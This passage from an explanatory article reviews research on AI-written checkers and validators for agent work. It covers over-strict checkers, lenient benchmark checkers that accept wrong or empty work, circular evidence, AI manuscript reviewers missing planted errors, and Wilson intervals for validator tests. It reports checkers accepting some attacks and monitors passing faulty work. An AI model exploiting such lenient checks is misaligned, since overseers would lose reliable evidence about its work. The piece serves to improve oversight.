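A model's score is the percentage of valid work its checkers accept plus the percentage of invalid work they reject, minus 100. Accepting everything or rejecting everything scores 0, and a perfect set of checkers scores 100. The table shows four of the 19 models.

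| Model | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67% | 95% | 7% | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 83% | 13% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 96% | 1% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21% | 90% | 4% | 10.6 |

Every model's checkers were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. Even GPT-6-astra's checkers failed to accept a third of the valid work, nearly always by rejecting it rather than crashing. On average across the 19 models, checkers accepted 79% of valid work on tool-calling tasks, but only 40% on software repairs and 28% on tasks judged by the agent's interactions or the resulting records.

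A low rate of accepted attacks can be misleading. On software repairs, GPT-5.1's checkers accepted no attacks, but they accepted no correct repairs either.

Most wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every case for their task. In one batch of 222 checkers written by GPT-6-astra, 123 accepted all the valid cases, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. Running each checker on one correct solution would have exposed those 76.

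### Tests that repeat the checker's mistake

The models could test their checkers before delivering them, but these tests often missed the problem. In one banking task, the agent has to submit a customer's card application and record a reason for closure. It may also look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing. GPT-6-astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted tools omitted this lookup, so the checker treated the lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid cases.

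GPT-6-astra's own example of a correct solution also left out the lookup, so it could not have revealed the omission. The example never passed, because the model had used up its allowance for actions in the simulated bank. The model delivered the checker and acknowledged that it had not finished testing it on correct work.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers by this model in detail. For eight of them, no correct example had passed before delivery. For the other eight, the tests passed but used only solutions that the mistaken rule happened to allow. One checker rejected any repair to Django, a framework for building websites, that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the task permitted such edits. The model had tested it on a repair to a different file. In another run, the same model wrote a checker for this task that accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten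 invalid ones, so the extra strictness had no benefit. (The researchers picked the 16 checkers to explain known failures, so the even split says nothing about how common each problem is.)

Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort did not help much, changing its score by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in another. At high effort, the model used more of its allowance exploring the task, often before it had written any checker. In one harness, it used up its allowance on 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at low effort. Yin and colleagues suggest that a harness could reserve part of the allowance for testing the finished checker, but they did not try this.

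### An audit of official checkers

Benchmarks come with official checkers, which tend to have the opposite fault. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited those of six benchmarks and found that most of the defects made them too lenient. (This is not the group that tested critics for coding agents.)

The audit was most detailed for Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate checking program for each task. The researchers examined the programs for 82 tasks in four stages:

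1. An AI agent, the auditor, read the programs and reported 723 suspected defects.
2. The researchers confirmed that the cited code existed for 715 of them.
3. A second agent saw only the reported defect and the program, and tried to refute the report. It had to reject the report if it had any doubt, and 158 survived.
4. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of the survivors against the real checkers. A counterexample is a concrete solution that should get the wrong verdict if the defect is real. In 36 cases it did, in 2 it did not, and 1 failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment.

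The 36 confirmed defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks. Counterexamples confirmed the defect in 36 of the 38 cases where they gave a clear answer, so the reports that the second agent accepted were quite reliable. The researchers ran no counterexamples for the reports that the second agent rejected, so some of those may also have described real defects. They tested the auditor itself on only two checkers. It reported nothing wrong with the correct one and found the planted defect in the other.

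One checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 described a checker that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict.

For the other benchmarks, the researchers mostly altered correct solutions and ran the results.

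| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept work with a missing step or slightly wrong value; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference solution with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, judged by a model) | 500 | 72 get different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
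| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 accept defective output |

The 24 τ²-bench tasks are all airline tasks in which the agent should leave the records unchanged. They appear to be the refusal tasks on which PolicyGuard made its gains. For 23 of them, the official score depends only on whether the records are unchanged, so a passing score shows that the agent made no forbidden change, but not that it explained the policy correctly.

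Official checkers may be more lenient because the people who write them usually have a reference solution to run. They would quickly notice if a checker rejected that solution, but they might never test the checker on a solution that is only slightly wrong. A model that writes a checker from the task alone has no known-correct solution to test it on. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers that Zhang and colleagues generated with their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

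### Circular evidence and over-literal reading

A validator can run real checks and still rely on the wrong evidence. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a validator that records its evidence. One model works out the requirements from the task without seeing the actor's account of its work. Other models propose, run and review a check for each requirement. Ordinary code then combines the results, so no model can award a pass by itself.

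The researchers used this system to choose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On 36 tasks, some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of these. A validator that used the same model to score the written record did so on 24. Checking one attempt with the system took tens of minutes, while producing it had taken about three.

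Of the six misses, two came from circular evidence, two from over-literal reading and two from checks that the system could not run.

Evidence is circular when it comes from the work that the validator is supposed to check. In one task, an agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth. It ranked them incorrectly and saved the wrong one. The validator compared the saved document with the agent's own ranking and approved the work because they matched. A validator for refunds would make the same mistake if it checked a €40 refund against the agent's note that the jacket cost €40 instead of against the order.

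A validator reads a requirement too literally when it enforces the wording beyond its purpose. In one video-processing task, the instructions named three libraries that the program could use. The validator rejected a correct program because it also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the model in every role with a stronger one, GPT-5.6-terra, and repeated some cases with known errors. On the document task, the stronger model stated only that the agent's record listed this document fifth. The verdict on the wrong document changed from pass to partial, though the model did not find the correct one. The stronger model also reversed the rejection of a correct attempt at the same task, which the weaker model had rejected because no output displayed a library's version number. The stronger model accepted other evidence that the agent had used the right version.

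Both models wrongly approved a repaired database after comparing its contents with the agent's own repair, and both wrongly rejected the video program for importing `sys`. These few hand-picked cases cannot show how often a stronger model helps, but they suggest that upgrading the model is not enough. A builder can also specify which records count as evidence and explain the purpose of each requirement.

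### Models as manuscript reviewers

Scientific papers are a harder test because most requirements are unwritten. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers and caught 12.1% of the errors. They caught 22.2% when told to cross-check the papers' claims.

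Without that instruction, Pixtral caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant despite a p-value of 0.08. Qwen caught 28% or less. When a number in the abstract or introduction contradicted the results, Pixtral caught the error 20% to 36% of the time and Qwen at most 3%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. A reader can spot a bad p-value within one sentence, but has to compare two parts of the paper to catch the other errors.

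The models' scores were no more useful. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, so a gate with a pass mark of 6 would have let almost everything through. Giving the models the figures raised the scores further but lowered the share of errors they caught.

Newer models do much better with suitable instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. With a one-sentence request for a review, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% and 11%, but detailed instructions raised this to 37% and 51%. A test result therefore applies only to a model with the instructions used in the test.

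Whether a check is compulsory also matters. One reviewing agent had the option to download cited papers but never used it, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, which had to download them, caught 47%. It also used models from several companies, which may explain part of the difference.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion.

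### Testing a validator before trusting it

A team can combine these methods to test its own validator. For a refund agent, the test set should contain four kinds of case:

- *Known-good work.* Include at least one correct refund for each type of request. A person should confirm the amounts from the shop's records, not from the agent's notes.
- *Valid unusual solutions.* Change something that the policy leaves open. The customer might agree with "go ahead" instead of "yes", or the agent might make an extra lookup that changes nothing.
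- *Planted errors.* Change one thing in a correct refund, such as using another item's price or sending the money twice. Include omissions, such as a skipped identity check, and a run in which the agent did nothing.
- *The actor's own errors*, in the format that the pipeline will use, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

The model that judges MCP-Atlas gave inconsistent verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks, so the team should run each case several times. It should also count missing verdicts separately, because when the validator crashes, a gate that blocks by default creates a false alarm on correct work, while one that allows by default lets errors through.

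The cases used to test a validator also need checking. Yin et al. and Zhang et al. both removed individual checks from official checkers to see whether any verdict changed. If a team removes the identity rule from its validator and no verdict changes, its cases do not test that rule.

The results should include the detection rate on wrong work and the false alarm rate on correct work, with valid but unusual solutions shown separately. Published studies may define these rates differently. Zubeldia and colleagues define a "false-positive rate" as the share of flags that are wrong. Their own system's rate was 2.8%, or three of 106 flags, on 15 astrophysics papers with no planted errors. The three false flags could be on one, two or three papers, so 7% to 20% of the papers had a false alarm.

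### How many cases are enough

Suppose a validator catches 40 of 50 planted errors. Its measured detection rate is 80%, but another 50 errors might give a different result. For small tests like this, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of cases, the Wilson interval is

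(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, this gives 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%.

| Test result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 errors caught | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 errors caught | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 0 of 50 correct refunds flagged | 0% | 0% to 7% |

Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the width of the interval. The usual textbook formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unsuitable here because it gives an interval from 0% to 0% for the last row, and 50 cases can't prove that false alarms never happen. The Wilson interval extends to 7%, or about 70 wrongly flagged refunds in every 1,000 correct ones.

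Small tests also make it hard to tell which of two validators is better. If a second validator catches the same 40 errors and 5 more, its measured rate is 90%, but that is only weak evidence that it is better. If the two were equally good, five differences would all favour the same validator by chance one time in 16.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. The nine valid cases in the banking task all failed because of one missing tool, so they count as one finding about the checker. Similarly, fifty errors planted in ten conversations may provide much less information than fifty planted in separate conversations.

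The interval also does not account for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose a validator catches 95% of wrong amounts but only 20% of skipped identity checks. On a test with equal numbers of each, its detection rate is 57.5%. If skipped checks make up 80% of the actor's real errors, its detection rate in use will be 35%. The team can estimate the real mix by having people review a random sample of the actor's work, including refunds that the validator approved. It can then weight the detection rate for each type of error by that type's share of the real errors.
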